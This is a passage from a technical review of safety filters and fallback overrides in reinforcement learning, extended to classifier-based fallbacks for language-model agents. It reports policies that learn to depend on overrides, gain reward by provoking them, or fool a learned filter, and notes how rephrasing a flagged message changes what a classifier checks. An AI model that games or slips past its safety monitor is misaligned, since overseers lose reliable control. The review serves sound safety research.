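The last row of the table follows Goodall and Belardinelli's *RECREG* (2026). They warn that a policy can get stuck proposing unsafe actions with high estimated rewards, and that crediting the proposal does not solve this. Their method gives each rejected proposal a value of zero and also updates the executed action. They prove that it converges to the best policy among those that choose only permitted actions.

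The proof requires that rewards are never negative, so that zero is the lowest possible value. If the drone lost a point for every second of flight, zero would be the highest possible value, and the update would favor blocked commands.

Current advice on this choice varies. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends that value estimates learn from the executed action as well as the unsafe proposal. *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (2026) keeps the filter outside the learning rule and measures the return of the filtered system as a whole. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) avoids the choice by giving the agent a list of permitted actions at every step, so the proposed and executed actions always match. However, the agent still learns nothing about actions that are not on the list.

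A learning algorithm can also credit the executed action while accounting for the filter. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, compare treating the filter as part of the environment with making it the last layer of the policy. In the second design, the value estimate covers only executed actions, but the training algorithm calculates how changing the proposed action would change the filter's output. They prove that the two designs have the same optimal values.

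### Many proposals, one executed action

In the filtered process, different proposals can earn the same reward, a weakness that the separation theorem does not rule out. Suppose the drone is half a metre from the edge of the safe set, and its filter limits its speed toward the edge to 0.5 m/s. Proposals of 0.6, 1 and 8 m/s all become 0.5 m/s, so they lead to the same next state and earn the same reward.

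Markgraf and colleagues call this action aliasing and prove that it occurs with filters that choose the closest safe action. An exact value estimate is the same for all these proposals, so training on it does not push the proposal from 8 m/s toward 0.5 m/s. In their simplified quadrotor example, the policy still proposed unsafe actions after 50 updates. Making the filter part of the policy does not help by itself, because small changes to an unsafe proposal may leave the filter's output unchanged.

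Their concern is that the agent may learn poorly, but aliasing also allows dependence in an agent that learns perfectly. Let π* be the best safe policy, and let π′ be any policy for which

φ(s, π′(s)) = π*(s) in every state s.

With the filter in place, π′ and π* execute the same actions and earn the same return, so both are optimal in the filtered process. But π* is safe without the filter, whereas π′ may propose full speed toward the wall wherever the filter would replace that with the right action. The theorem guarantees the performance of a policy together with its filter, so it applies equally to both.

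The number of such ties depends on the filter. A filter that picks the closest safe action creates them only where the best action is at the limit of what the filter permits, while one that switches to a fallback creates them only where the fallback's action is the best one available. A drone that has to stop at a wall as quickly as possible meets both conditions, because its best action is to brake hard at the last moment.

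### When leaving the braking to the fallback pays

A toy example with invented numbers shows how an agent can do better by relying on the fallback, rather than merely being indifferent to it. A drone flying at its top speed of 8 m/s must stop at a line 24 metres ahead without crossing it. It earns 10 points minus the number of seconds it takes. The fallback brakes at 4 m/s², so it takes control 8 metres from the line.

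If the network flies at full speed until the override, the drone cruises for 2 seconds and brakes for 2 seconds, which earns 6 points. Suppose instead that the network starts braking x metres before the fallback would, just hard enough to stop at the line. The trip then takes

(16 − x)/8 + 2(8 + x)/8 = 4 + x/8 seconds.

With x = 8, the drone earns only 5 points. Letting the fallback brake therefore pays one point more than braking early.

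A network that brakes at full strength exactly 8 metres from the line also earns 6 points. But suppose its braking point varies at random by up to a metre in either direction. It loses time when it brakes too early but not when it brakes too late, because by then the fallback has already taken over. If the network aims for 8 metres, it loses 0.03 seconds on average, and if it aims for 7 metres or less, it loses nothing. It therefore earns more reward by leaving all the braking to the fallback.

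The network has then learned to rely on the fallback for precise braking. If someone removes the fallback, a drone that starts braking 7 metres from the line crosses it at 2.8 m/s, and one that never learned to brake crosses it at 8 m/s.

Wu and colleagues describe a benefit of filtering that could have the same effect. Their robots learned feints and sudden turns earlier when they trained with a filter. The researchers attribute this to the filter braking or steadying the robot near danger, which let training focus on the game. But a policy may not learn to brake if the filter always does it during training.

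The usual remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the filter intervenes. Markgraf and colleagues use

penalty = w · |proposed action − executed action|²,

where w sets its strength. In principle, this breaks the tie at no cost. The best safe policy π* proposes only safe actions, so it never pays the penalty and stays optimal, while π′ now earns less.

When the network is imprecise, the penalty slows the drone. In the toy example, a fixed penalty of 0.25 points per override is just enough to make the network aim for 9 metres, so that it never needs the fallback. The drone then loses 0.125 seconds on average. With a smaller penalty, some overrides remain because the time saved outweighs the penalty for a few of them.

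In experiments by Markgraf and colleagues, the effect of penalties varied with the task and the learning algorithm. With A2C, which draws its actions at random from a learned distribution, penalties clearly improved the return on tasks that involved steadying a pendulum or a quadrotor. They slightly reduced it in a navigation task where the best route passes close to obstacles. With TD3, strong penalties could make performance on the pendulum task much worse. The navigation result fits the toy example, because random variation triggers more penalties near the boundary and so gives the agent a reason to stay further away than the task requires.

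### Timers and latches as hidden state

The theorem treats the filter as a fixed function φ(s, a) of the state s and the proposed action a. A filter with a latch or a minimum-time rule does not fit this description if s contains only the drone's position and speed. Suppose the drone hovers 5 metres from the wall and the network proposes flying sideways. If no override is under way, the drone flies sideways. If the fallback took control one second ago and holds it for two seconds, the drone keeps hovering. The executed action therefore depends on what happened earlier, even though the state and the proposed action are the same in both cases.

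For an agent that cannot observe the timer, the filtered process is no longer a Markov decision process, so the theorem's guarantees of convergence and optimality do not apply. The system can still stay safe, because safety depends only on the executed actions.

A hidden timer can also keep an agent from learning that an override reduces its future reward. Suppose the drone can reach the same position and speed either by braking itself or through an override that starts the timer. From there it can expect 10 points if the network is in control and 4 if the timer is running. If the timer is running on a fifth of its visits, an agent that observes only position and speed learns the average, 8.8 points. Q-learning then gives both routes the same future value, even though the override leads to 6 fewer points. The average the agent is trying to learn also shifts whenever the policy changes how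 often it triggers overrides.

Adding the active controller and the remaining time to the agent's observations solves this problem. The executed action is again a fixed function of what the agent observes, so standard convergence results apply. Goodall and Belardinelli do the same for safety rules that depend on the past, adding the state of a small automaton that tracks the rule. The automaton has 31 states for a submarine game in which the player must surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver.

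Even with these observations, the filter is not perfect, because a perfect filter passes every safe proposal and this one blocks some while its timer runs. The agent can learn the best policy under the timer, but that policy may get less reward than the best safe policy without one.

The timer does not cause this problem if the agent credits the executed action, because the record then contains the fallback's command and its result, which do not depend on why the fallback was in control. Orseau and Armstrong make a similar point about interruptions that depend on the past. They count an interruption as part of the agent's policy, so it does not change how the environment responds to an action.

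A timer that the agent can observe may even discourage dependence. In the toy example, suppose the drone has another task after it reaches the line, and the fallback holds control for 12.45 seconds, as it does in Jäger and colleagues' delivery robot. Braking takes 2 of those seconds, so an override delays the next task by 10.45 seconds. The imprecise network loses only 0.125 seconds on average by aiming to brake at 9 metres, so it now does better by braking for itself.

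## Experiments on dependence and cooperation with the filter

In theory, a policy can be optimal with its filter and dangerous without it. To test whether training produces such policies, an experimenter can freeze the trained policy and run it with the override on, then off. If success or safety drops with the override off, the policy depends on it.

A drop shows only that the policy needs the override. To show that the policy also gains by provoking overrides, the experimenter has to compare it with a policy that stays safe by itself, with the override on for both. To show that the policy has learned to get unsafe actions past the filter, the experimenter has to find unsafe actions that reach the motors while the filter is running, and show that the policy learned to cause them.

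### 880 agents and a docking task

Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, ran the on/off test on a large scale. In their main task, a spacecraft starts at rest 100 to 150 metres from another and must come within 20 metres at less than 0.2 m/s. The override enforces a speed limit that falls with the distance d in metres:

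speed ≤ 0.2 + 0.00205·d metres per second.

The speed limit is about 0.41 m/s at 100 metres and 0.24 m/s at 20 metres. The task has two-dimensional and three-dimensional versions, and the experiments also include an easier task, balancing a pendulum.

The team used switching filters and optimisation filters, each in an explicit form with a precomputed safe set and an implicit form that simulates the fallback. They also used five training configurations. Some agents trained without an override, with or without a penalty for unsafe behaviour. Others trained with an override and either no penalty or a penalty of 0.001 points per overridden step, compared with 1 point for docking. In the fifth configuration, the training data recorded the executed action instead of the agent's proposal.

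They trained ten agents with different random seeds for each combination and tested each agent 100 times. They used two learning algorithms, SAC and proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which learns only from its current policy's behaviour. The table gives success rates for PPO agents that trained with an override, first with it on and then with it off:

| Override type | 2D, no penalty | 2D, penalty | 3D, no penalty | 3D, penalty |
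|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit switching | 0.85 → 0.83 | 0.88 → 0.89 | 0.60 → 0.55 | 0.94 → 0.93 |
| Implicit switching | 0.92 → 0.34 | 0.73 → 0.46 | 0.50 → 0.44 | 0.89 → 0.92 |
| Explicit optimisation | 0.96 → 0.23 | 0.93 → 0.80 | 0.68 → 0.54 | 0.89 → 0.89 |
| Implicit optimisation | 0.96 → 0.19 | 0.95 → 0.77 | 0.03 → 0.00 | 0.03 → 0.00 |

In two dimensions, agents trained without a penalty mostly failed without the override for three of the four override types. Training with the penalty made the drop in success smaller. In three dimensions, removing the override did not reduce success for agents trained with a penalty and implicit switching, because the override had changed only one action in their 1,000 test runs.

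The problem was different in three dimensions (bottom row), where the filter intervened on practically every step, even with agents that had learned to respect the speed limit by themselves. Those agents docked in 80% of runs without the filter and in 3% with it.

Success rates can also hide dependence on the override for safety. In two dimensions, the unpenalised agents with explicit switching docked almost as often without the override as with it, but without it they broke the safety limits on 155 of 230 steps in an average run. With the penalty, the average fell to about one unsafe step per run.

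In the pendulum task, PPO agents whose training data recorded the executed action stayed upright for the full 200 steps with the override but for only 65 without it. The other PPO agents lasted 200 steps either way. In the docking tasks, training on the executed action almost never produced a successful docking. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues explain that algorithms like PPO have to learn from the actions they propose, so recording the filter's action instead gives them the wrong data.

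Hamilton and colleagues found dependence more often with PPO than with SAC. The docking results only weakly support this, because SAC agents docked in at most 6% of two-dimensional runs, so removing the override could hardly lower their success rate. Removing it still made many of them much less safe. With implicit switching and no penalty, their average score fell from 0.5 to −49, largely because every step above the speed limit lowers the score.

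### How much of the drop comes from the override

Agents that had never trained with an override also did badly without one. In Hamilton and colleagues' two-dimensional docking test, such PPO agents docked in 73% of runs with an implicit switching override and 27% without it. These agents could not have learned to rely on an override, so a drop in performance when the override is turned off does not prove that training with one caused the drop.

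The more likely explanation is that their training did not teach them the speed limit. The ordinary reward did not include it, and the override enforced it for the other agents. Agents that trained without an override but were penalized for speeding docked in 91% of runs with the override and 93% without it. Hamilton and colleagues therefore recommend training with a penalty and no override in simulation, and using an override with a penalty where training itself has to be safe.

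They also stress that only some of the agents in each group became dependent, and that other random seeds might have given different results. The spread they print beside each success rate doesn't show how much the agents differed. It is the spread of individual yes-or-no outcomes, which for a success rate p is always

√(p(1 − p)).

For p = 0.34 this gives 0.47, which matches the printed value. Ten agents that each dock a third of the time would produce the same figure as ten agents of which three always dock and seven almost never do.

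The baselines better show how much results vary by chance. The total of 880 agents implies that the team trained a separate baseline group, without an override, for each of the four override types. From the paper's description, these groups should differ only by chance when they fly without an override, yet their average success in two dimensions ranged from 0.20 to 0.47.

Differences of this size make it hard to compare separately trained groups. With implicit switching, penalised agents docked more often without the override than unpenalised ones (0.46 against 0.34), but the gap could easily be due to chance. The unpenalised agents' fall from 0.92 to 0.34 is much stronger evidence, because the same agents flew in both tests.

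### How large the penalty has to be

Unlike Hamilton and colleagues, Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues varied the size of the penalty. They used a simulated quadrotor that had to fly a figure of eight in five seconds. The path went slightly beyond the position limits, so the drone could not follow it exactly and stay safe. The filter ran throughout training, and the penalty was α times the squared size of each correction. Every training run began in a state from which the filter could find a safe plan.

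They trained each kind of policy five times and tested it from 100 starting points. The best possible return was 250:

| Training | Return with filter | Return without filter | Input-rate score with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200.2 | 222.1 | 16.4 |
| No filter, penalty of 0.1 per violation | 210.3 | 222.2 | 4.7 |
| Filter, α = 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 | 9.4 |
| Filter, α = 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 | 7.5 |
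| Filter, α = 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 | 3.8 |
| Filter, α = 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 | 3.0 |

The policy with the best return under the filter could barely fly the course without it. Raising α from 1 to 10 lowered the filtered return by only 1.6% and brought the unfiltered return up to the same level. The unfiltered return still varied widely at α = 10, with a standard deviation of 50 points compared with 14 under the filter.

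Every policy in the study broke the limits when it flew without the filter, though policies trained with a larger penalty did so less often. Policies trained with a large penalty needed little help from the filter to follow the path, but they still needed it to stay safe.

It also made the filtered flight smoother, because a policy that pushes less at the boundary gives the filter less to correct. The input-rate score fell from 9.4 at the smallest α to 3.0 at the largest.

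Adding a filter after training also caused problems. The policy trained with neither filter nor penalty lost 22 points when the team switched the filter on. They conclude that the same filter should run during training and operation, and they accept that the policy will depend on it somewhat because they assume nobody will remove it.

With the filter on, the share of training steps that broke a limit fell from 83% to 0.22%. The remaining violations occurred because the team let the filter relax its limits when it could not otherwise find a plan.

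Policies with filtered actions and safe starting states reached a return of 200 in 2.5 times fewer training steps than ordinary training. With all three changes, each step took five times as long to compute, so the method is more useful on a physical robot than in a fast simulator, where steps take little time.

### Finishing sooner with the filter's help

The docking experiments also contain some evidence that agents gained from frequent overrides. These are averages for PPO agents in two dimensions with the explicit optimisation filter on:

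| Training | Success | Steps per run | Steps overridden |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, penalty for unsafe behaviour | 0.68 | 794 | 135 |
| Filter, penalty for overrides | 0.93 | 512 | 199 |
| Filter, no penalty | 0.96 | 327 | 288 |

The unpenalised agents docked most often and finished much sooner, while the filter changed 88% of their actions. They were close to the fastest approach that the speed limit allows. Each step lasts a second, and a spacecraft that flies at the limit from 125 metres to 20 metres needs

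∫ dd/(0.2 + 0.00205·d) = ln(0.457/0.241)/0.00205 ≈ 311 seconds.

An agent can fly this approach by thrusting toward the target and letting the filter hold its speed at the limit. With the filter off, the same agents broke the safety limits on 127 of 137 steps in an average run and docked in only 23% of runs.

The reward gave the agents a strong reason to hurry. The penalised and unpenalised agents' runs differed in average length by 185 steps, and with the discount the team used, a reward that arrives 185 steps later counts about an eighth as much. The drone that left its braking to the fallback had the same kind of incentive.

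A perfectly precise policy could fly at the speed limit by itself, so relying on the filter gives a gain only over agents that learned to keep a margin below the limit. Hamilton and colleagues did not design the experiment to test for this gain. Failed runs can last up to 1,000 steps, which may inflate the first row's average. The two groups with over 90% success are a fairer comparison, and of these, the faster group relied more on the filter.

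The evidence from the drone is weaker. The return under the filter was 3.4 points higher with α = 1 than with α = 10, but the standard deviation was about 14 points in both cases.

### When overrides become rare

Fewer corrections over time may mean that a policy is learning to be safe. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (Zhou, Zarrouki and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated car that learned to drift along a curved road. The agent chose a target curvature and an estimate of the road's friction. A predictive filter adjusted the curvature to keep the car within 1.5 metres of its path, and a separate controller then set the steering and drive force.

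The paper shows three runs from different stages of training. In the early run, the filter made large corrections, but the car still strayed far enough to end the run. In the two later runs, the corrections were smaller, even though the reward did not penalize them. In the end, the car with the filter was on average 26% closer to its path than a car whose agent had trained without one.

Zhou and colleagues suggest that engineers could remove the filter after enough training to save computing time. They did not test the trained agent without it, and three runs are too few to establish that the remaining corrections are unimportant, since the filter may be necessary in only a few dangerous moments.

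*Learning When to Act* (Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues, 2026) reports several policies that never triggered the override during testing, so switching it off would not have changed their test results. The agents choose both a command and how long to hold it before the next decision. If a prediction shows the machine tilting too far, the override substitutes a standard linear controller and the shortest holding time. The agent receives a 100-point penalty for each override, while its other rewards add up to at most 18 points per decision.

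Agents trained with SAC triggered no overrides in the standard tests on a pendulum, a cart with a pole and a simplified quadrotor. The penalty was therefore large enough to produce policies that did not need the override in those tests.

But a policy can trigger the override more often when conditions change. A policy trained with deep Q-learning hardly ever triggered it on the standard cart, but did so on 13.9% of steps when the system was 30% lighter than in training. An on/off test under normal conditions would not have shown this, so engineers should also run the test with changed masses, winds or sensor errors.

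Haroon and colleagues call the override essential because agents without it chose shorter holding times. The average fell from 0.385 to 0.266 seconds on the pendulum and from 0.308 to 0.167 seconds on the cart. But the comparison seems to be between separately trained policies, and it removes the penalty along with the override. It suggests that training with both helped, but it doesn't show whether a trained agent needs the override.

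Some agents never learned to work with the override. Those trained with PPO either used the shortest holding time or kept triggering the override, regardless of the reward for longer times. Another pendulum agent had a fixed holding time of 0.4 seconds and could choose only the command. The override fired on 80.6% of its steps and cut the average holding time to 0.118 seconds.

### Competition between filtered robots

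A robot with an opponent faces a further risk, because the opponent can look for situations that its policy or filter handles badly. Wu and colleagues measure this as exploitability. Let V* be the payoff a player can guarantee with the best possible play, and let J(π, π′) be the expected payoff of policy π against an opponent π′. Then

exploitability of π = V* − the lowest J(π, π′) over all opponents π′.

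An exploitability of zero means that no opponent can hold the player below V*.

In these terms, their theorem about perfect filters means that equilibrium policies have zero exploitability among safe policies. If a player could gain by switching to another safe policy, they could make the same gain in the filtered game, because a perfect filter leaves every action of a safe policy unchanged. This would contradict the equilibrium, in which neither player can gain by switching.

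The experiments test the approach with learned, imperfect filters and with some opponents that do not play safely.

Two simulated four-legged robots start at opposite ends of a 5.2 by 3 metre field, and each tries to reach the other's line first. A robot loses at once if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. In another version, one robot attacks and the other defends until time runs out.

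The team's method, Safety to Competence (S2C), first trains a fallback and an estimate of safety against an opponent that tries to cause failures. The two form a filter, which runs while the robots learn to play against current and earlier versions of each other, and stays on in later games. At each step, the filter searches for a nearby action that its estimate certifies as safe, and uses the fallback if it finds none. The method does not penalize overrides.

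The opponents came from four other training methods. One ended a training game after any violation, and another deducted a fixed penalty. CPO and a Lagrangian method, which adjusts its penalty during training, tried to keep violations within a budget. The team tested each method as trained and again with the S2C filter added afterwards. The table gives win rates and the share of games without a violation by that player, with arrows for the change when they added the filter:

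| Method | Race: wins | Race: safe games | Attack and defence: wins | Attack and defence: safe games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S2C | 76.5% | 90.0% | 77.5% | 87.9% |
| Early termination | 56.0 → 51.3% | 84.2 → 87.6% | 68.1 → 46.0% | 69.7 → 69.1% |
| Fixed penalty | 52.8 → 53.5% | 75.9 → 89.2% | 51.4 → 41.6% | 68.9 → 76.6% |
| CPO | 37.6 → 40.5% | 65.3 → 84.3% | 22.3 → 30.6% | 46.9 → 71.4% |
| Lagrangian | 37.2 → 44.6% | 69.1 → 91.5% | 63.0 → 49.5% | 67.6 → 75.7% |

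Adding the filter after training usually made the robots safer but not much better at winning. In the attack-and-defence game, it lowered the win rates of three methods by 10 to 22 percentage points. Wu and colleagues explain that these policies kept proposing unsafe actions, so the filter interrupted them often. The drone showed a similar mismatch with a filter added only after training.

In the race, the strongest opponent in the pool beat S2C by a net 11 percentage points (its win rate minus S2C's). The other methods lost by 54 to 75 points. The pool included policies without filters, so S2C did well even against opponents that could break the safety rules. But its true exploitability could be higher than 11 points, because the team did not train a new opponent to beat each finished policy.

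Real robots also played the attack-and-defence game against a human opponent, ten times in each role. The S2C robot scored seven touchdowns as attacker, with eight safe runs, and held out until time expired in seven rounds as defender, with nine safe runs. The best of the other methods had five touchdowns and six successful defences. These differences are small for ten rounds. The robots using the other methods played without the filter, so the test doesn't separate the benefit of training with the filter from the benefit of having it on during play.

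Wu and colleagues say that S2C learns to cooperate with its filter. The results support this in that the policy and filter perform well together. But the team did not test S2C with the filter off or report override counts, so it is unclear whether the policy learned to avoid overrides or to make good use of them.

### Getting past the filter

There is much less evidence that policies learn to defeat their filters. Saunders and colleagues reported an agent that fooled a learned filter, so it can happen, but one early case gives little idea of how often it does.

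S2C offers limited evidence on whether a policy learns to exploit errors in its filter, since its filter also relies on a learned estimate of safety. Its robots still broke the rules in 10% of races. If the policy had learned to exploit the filter's errors, it should have broken the rules more often than policies given the filter only after training. Those policies broke them in 8% to 16% of races, so there is no sign that it did. However, a violation meant losing at once, so the policy had little to gain from exploiting the filter. A fairer test would reward unsafe behaviour that the filter is supposed to block.

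Damare and colleagues used a different kind of attack. They searched for misleading states in their microgrid, and the states they found defeated the neural controller but not the monitor.

### Retraining while the fallback is in control

A policy that resumes unchanged after an override may repeat the mistake that triggered the override. Phan and colleagues therefore include a module that retrains the neural controller while the fallback runs the machine. The controller can still propose actions during this time, but none reach the motors. The researchers prefer reinforcement learning with a penalty for unrecoverable proposals over the other training methods they considered.

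Damare and colleagues applied this scheme to their microgrid. The controller loses 1,000 points when its proposal triggers a takeover and earns 100 for keeping the voltage close to its target. When the voltage is further off, the controller loses points in proportion to the squared error. After a takeover, the module adds the rejected proposal and its penalty to the training data.

It can then either record the fallback's actions and their measured results, or query the neural controller for the action it would have taken and simulate one step of the result. Both methods brought similar benefits in the team's experiments, so the team prefers to record the fallback, which requires no model of the grid. They also found that the policy changed more steadily when they kept the original training data and replaced it gradually.

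The amount of new data depends on how long the fallback stays in control. Even at the longest setting, an average override adds only about 16 samples to the million from the original training. Returning control later would provide more data but would also keep the better-performing controller inactive for longer.

Hamilton and colleagues planned a similar method for training agents from scratch, which would record the fallback's action together with an estimate of what the rejected proposal would have done. They left it for future work, so their experiments with 880 agents did not test whether it reduces dependence.

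### Latches and timers with a learning agent

None of these experiments compares different hysteresis bands or dwell times to see how they affect what an agent learns. In the docking, drone and robot-game experiments, the filter checks each proposal separately, so an override can end at the next step. Haroon and colleagues let their agents choose how long to hold a command, but an override lasts only for the shortest holding time. Damare and colleagues combine retraining with a stricter return rule, but they compared settings by how long overrides lasted, not by what the controller learned.

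Cao and colleagues came closer with their four-legged robot, which learned under a timer, but their comparison does not isolate the timer's effect.

Researchers could test this directly by training the same kind of agent under three rules for returning from the fallback: immediate return, a hysteresis band and a timer. Some of the agents trained with the timer would see it and others would not. The researchers would then count the switches and run the on/off test on every agent.

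The docking task would suit this well. In two dimensions, the unpenalised agents with implicit switching were overridden on an average of 137 steps per run. If each of these were a separate takeover that kept the fallback in control for ten steps, the overrides alone would exceed the 1,000-step limit. An agent under such a timer would have to learn to respect the speed limit itself or run out of time before docking.

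## What carries over to language-model agents

In every system so far, a monitor could measure a quantity such as distance, speed or voltage. AI companies now use a similar design for large language models, which have no such quantity. A language model generates text, and as an agent it also acts by calling tools such as a web browser. A classifier, a model trained to recognise certain kinds of content, checks what the agent reads, writes or is about to do. If the classifier flags something, the system refuses, halts the task or passes it to a more cautious model.

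| Part | Drone | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|
| State | Distance and speed | The conversation or task so far, and whatever the agent has changed outside it |
| Capable policy | A neural network | A highly capable language model |
| Monitor | A braking formula or a simulation | A classifier |
| Fallback | Braking and hovering | A refusal, a halt or a more cautious model |
| Time step | A tenth of a second | A message or a tool call |

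### What the theory needs and text lacks

The definition of a recoverable region mentions only states, actions and forbidden states, so it applies to text unchanged. For a chatbot that can only write, a forbidden state could be one in which it has already delivered dangerous instructions. A refusal adds no instructions, so it works from every state that is not already forbidden, and it does not have to start early the way a car has to brake before it reaches an obstacle. Recognising dangerous instructions is harder. Nobody has a formula for it, so safety depends almost entirely on the classifier.

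An agent with tools has something like a braking distance. Suppose it has shut down a hospital's old booking system and has not yet started the new one. If the monitor halts it now, patients can't book appointments, so the state is outside the halt's recoverable region even though every step was part of a reasonable plan. The drone's recoverable region follows from its braking acceleration alone, but working out the agent's would require knowing what happens if it stops at each point in the task.

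A classifier's score is an unreliable safety margin because a single message can move it from one end of its range to the other. A hysteresis band still helps when the score wavers around a threshold, but it cannot guarantee more than one message between switches. A timer that counts messages can enforce a longer minimum gap.

The average dwell-time theorem is harder to replace. It requires a Lyapunov function that decreases under each controller, and a conversation has no obvious resting point from which such a function could measure distance. Two models that take turns might drift further from the user's question than either would alone, but nobody can prove or rule out divergence without first defining the quantity that would grow. Control barrier functions and sliding motion also do not carry over, because both require a rate of change.

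The incentive analysis of overrides carries over better to language-model agents, because a Markov decision process does not require a distance between states. But for these agents, the process's state has to include the whole history of the task.

### Agents that change their own controllers

Eslami and Yu keep the mathematics by keeping a physical machine in the loop. In *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems*, they define agency as the authority to change parts of a control system while it runs, and they distinguish five levels:

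1. The controller is fixed or follows a preset switching rule.
2. The agent adjusts the controller's parameters and keeps a memory.
3. The agent chooses among existing controllers and tools.
4. The agent rearranges the components, for example by adding a trajectory planner.
5. The agent revises its goals and designs new control arrangements.

A system with a capable policy and a fallback is at level 1 if the policy is fixed and a preset rule switches between them, however powerful the policy is. If the policy keeps learning, the system is at level 2. An agent that decides for itself when to call a more cautious controller is at level 3.

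Their main theorem extends the average dwell-time condition to all five levels. Let λ be the rate at which the Lyapunov function falls when the agent changes nothing. The system converges if

λ > L₁ρ + L₂η + βδ + ln μ₁/τ₁ + ln μ₂/τ₂.

ρ limits how fast the agent adjusts parameters, η limits how fast it revises goals and designs, and δ is the total delay from sensing, reasoning and tool calls. The constants L₁, L₂ and β set how much these slow the decay of the Lyapunov function. The average time between changes of controller is τ₁, and each change can multiply the Lyapunov function by up to μ₁. For rearrangements of components, the corresponding values are τ₂ and μ₂.

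All five terms draw on the same margin, so an agent that adapts faster has to switch less often. With no delay and only adaptation and controller switching, the condition becomes

τ₁ > ln μ₁/(λ − L₁ρ).

Eslami and Yu use λ = 0.609, μ₁ = 2.2 and L₁ = 0.8 in their simulations. With these values, adaptation at ρ = 0.5 raises the required average time between switches from 1.3 to 3.8 seconds. Above ρ = 0.76, no average time between switches, however long, satisfies the condition.

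As with the drone, a hysteresis band can provide the required time between switches. If the thresholds are at h and −h on a decision score that changes at a rate of at most M, switches are at least 2h/M apart. The score may depend on the agent's memory, parameters and tool outputs as well as on the machine, so M must be at least as large as the fastest rate of change that any of them can cause. The proof assumes that all of these change smoothly, which is not true of a search result that arrives all at once.

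The simulations used a system with two state variables and two stable controllers, and no language model took part. In the run that converged, ρ was 0.15, the delay was 0.03 seconds and the dwell time was 4 seconds. The margin left over was

0.609 − 0.120 − 0.075 − 0.197 = 0.217.

In the run that diverged, ρ was 3.5, the delay was 0.20 seconds and the dwell time was 0.4 seconds, which gives a margin of −4.662. Eslami and Yu conclude that the sign of the margin reliably predicts instability.

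Two runs are weak support for that conclusion, since the condition is sufficient but not necessary and all three settings changed at once. In the printed equations, the adapted parameter does not affect the motion, so fast switching and delay must have caused the divergence. The value of λ also leaves out the delayed part of the motion. When that part is included, the slower controller's state decays at a rate of only about 0.10, even with zero delay. A quadratic Lyapunov function can then fall at a rate of at most 0.20, but the terms that rate must exceed add up to 0.39 in the converging run, so the theorem did not guarantee that the run would converge.

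These results concern agents that control physical plants. The model sets ambiguity in language to zero, and Eslami and Yu acknowledge that the constants may be hard to bound for a large language model. For an agent that only handles text, the inequality suggests, at most by analogy, that faster learning, longer delays and more frequent switching may be harmful together even if each is harmless alone.

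### How deployed systems hand control back

In September 2025, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would pass sensitive conversations to reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer (*Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone*, 2025). The company began testing the system later that month. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that the switch can happen in the middle of a chat, applies message by message and is temporary (quoted in Willison, 2025).

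This design has no latch, so the default model can answer again once a new message no longer triggers the classifier. Turley's statement describes an early test, so it may not match how ChatGPT works in late 2026.

The switching rule may also change through learning, whereas engineers fix the takeover rule in advance in the control designs. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a router that chooses between a fast model and a reasoning model and is continuously trained on signals such as when users switch models. The card predates the safety routing and does not establish that the safety rule learns in the same way. If it did, users who kept leaving the cautious model could gradually train the router to choose it less often.

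OpenAI has also worked on improving the capable policy so that fewer cases need the override. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that retraining the default model cut responses that fell short of the desired behaviour by 65–80%.

Anthropic uses a latch, which keeps a conversation on the fallback model after a switch. When a conversation with an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, hit a safety filter, users could choose to continue with Claude Sonnet 4 for the rest of the conversation. The apps now switch by default. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, classifiers check every request to the Fable models, the company's most capable public ones. Claude Opus 5 answers flagged requests about biology or the development of frontier language models, and Claude Opus 4.8 answers those about offensive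 cybersecurity.

The conversation then stays with the Opus model until the user switches back. Users can also turn off automatic switching, so that a flagged request pauses the conversation instead. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* describes the same latch one level down, where Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 are the capable models.

A latch makes sense here because the cause of an override often persists. Backing away from a wall changes the drone's distance from it, but a flagged request remains in the conversation after Opus answers it. Anthropic warns that a user who then switches back to Fable may trigger another fallback. Editing the message often helps because it changes the state that the classifier checks. When the fallback is a refusal, Anthropic likewise tells developers to remove or rephrase the message that caused it, because otherwise the refusals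 continue.

Developers who use Anthropic's programming interface have to enable the fallback themselves. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, later requests in the conversation go straight to the fallback model for about an hour after a switch. This avoids paying for attempts that the classifier would probably reject again. The system may still try the capable model at any time, so the hour isn't a guaranteed dwell time. Whenever the capable model returns, the classifier still checks its requests, so the hold never delays a takeover by the fallback.

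A false alarm overrides the capable model for longer with a latch or a timer than with a per-message rule. Suppose the classifier wrongly flags 1% of messages at random and nobody switches back by hand. With a per-message rule, the capable model answers 99% of messages. With a latch, it answers an average of 78% in a 50-message conversation, because about 40% of such conversations contain at least one false alarm. However, if the false alarm comes from a file that stays in the conversation, the per-message rule may also override the capable model on every later message, in which case the latch makes little difference.

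The classifiers check everything the model reads, including search results and files, so content the user never typed can trigger a switch. *Classifier Fallback & Billing* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) called the safeguards for Fable 5 "deliberately conservative" at its launch in June 2026.

A switch between models can also change the rest of the state, unlike a switch between the drone's controllers. The Opus fallback models cannot read Claude Fable 5.1's internal reasoning, so the programming interface drops that reasoning at the switch. If the classifier interrupts a reply partway through, the fallback model continues from the visible text if the reply is streaming, and otherwise starts the reply again without that text. Frequent switching could therefore make an agent lose part of its working memory.

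The fallback model, Opus, also lacks the verification that a Simplex safety controller has. Anthropic treats it as lower-risk because it is less capable in the areas concerned. The last fallback is a refusal. Opus's own safety classifiers may block the request again, and if Opus is overloaded, the developer gets the original refusal.

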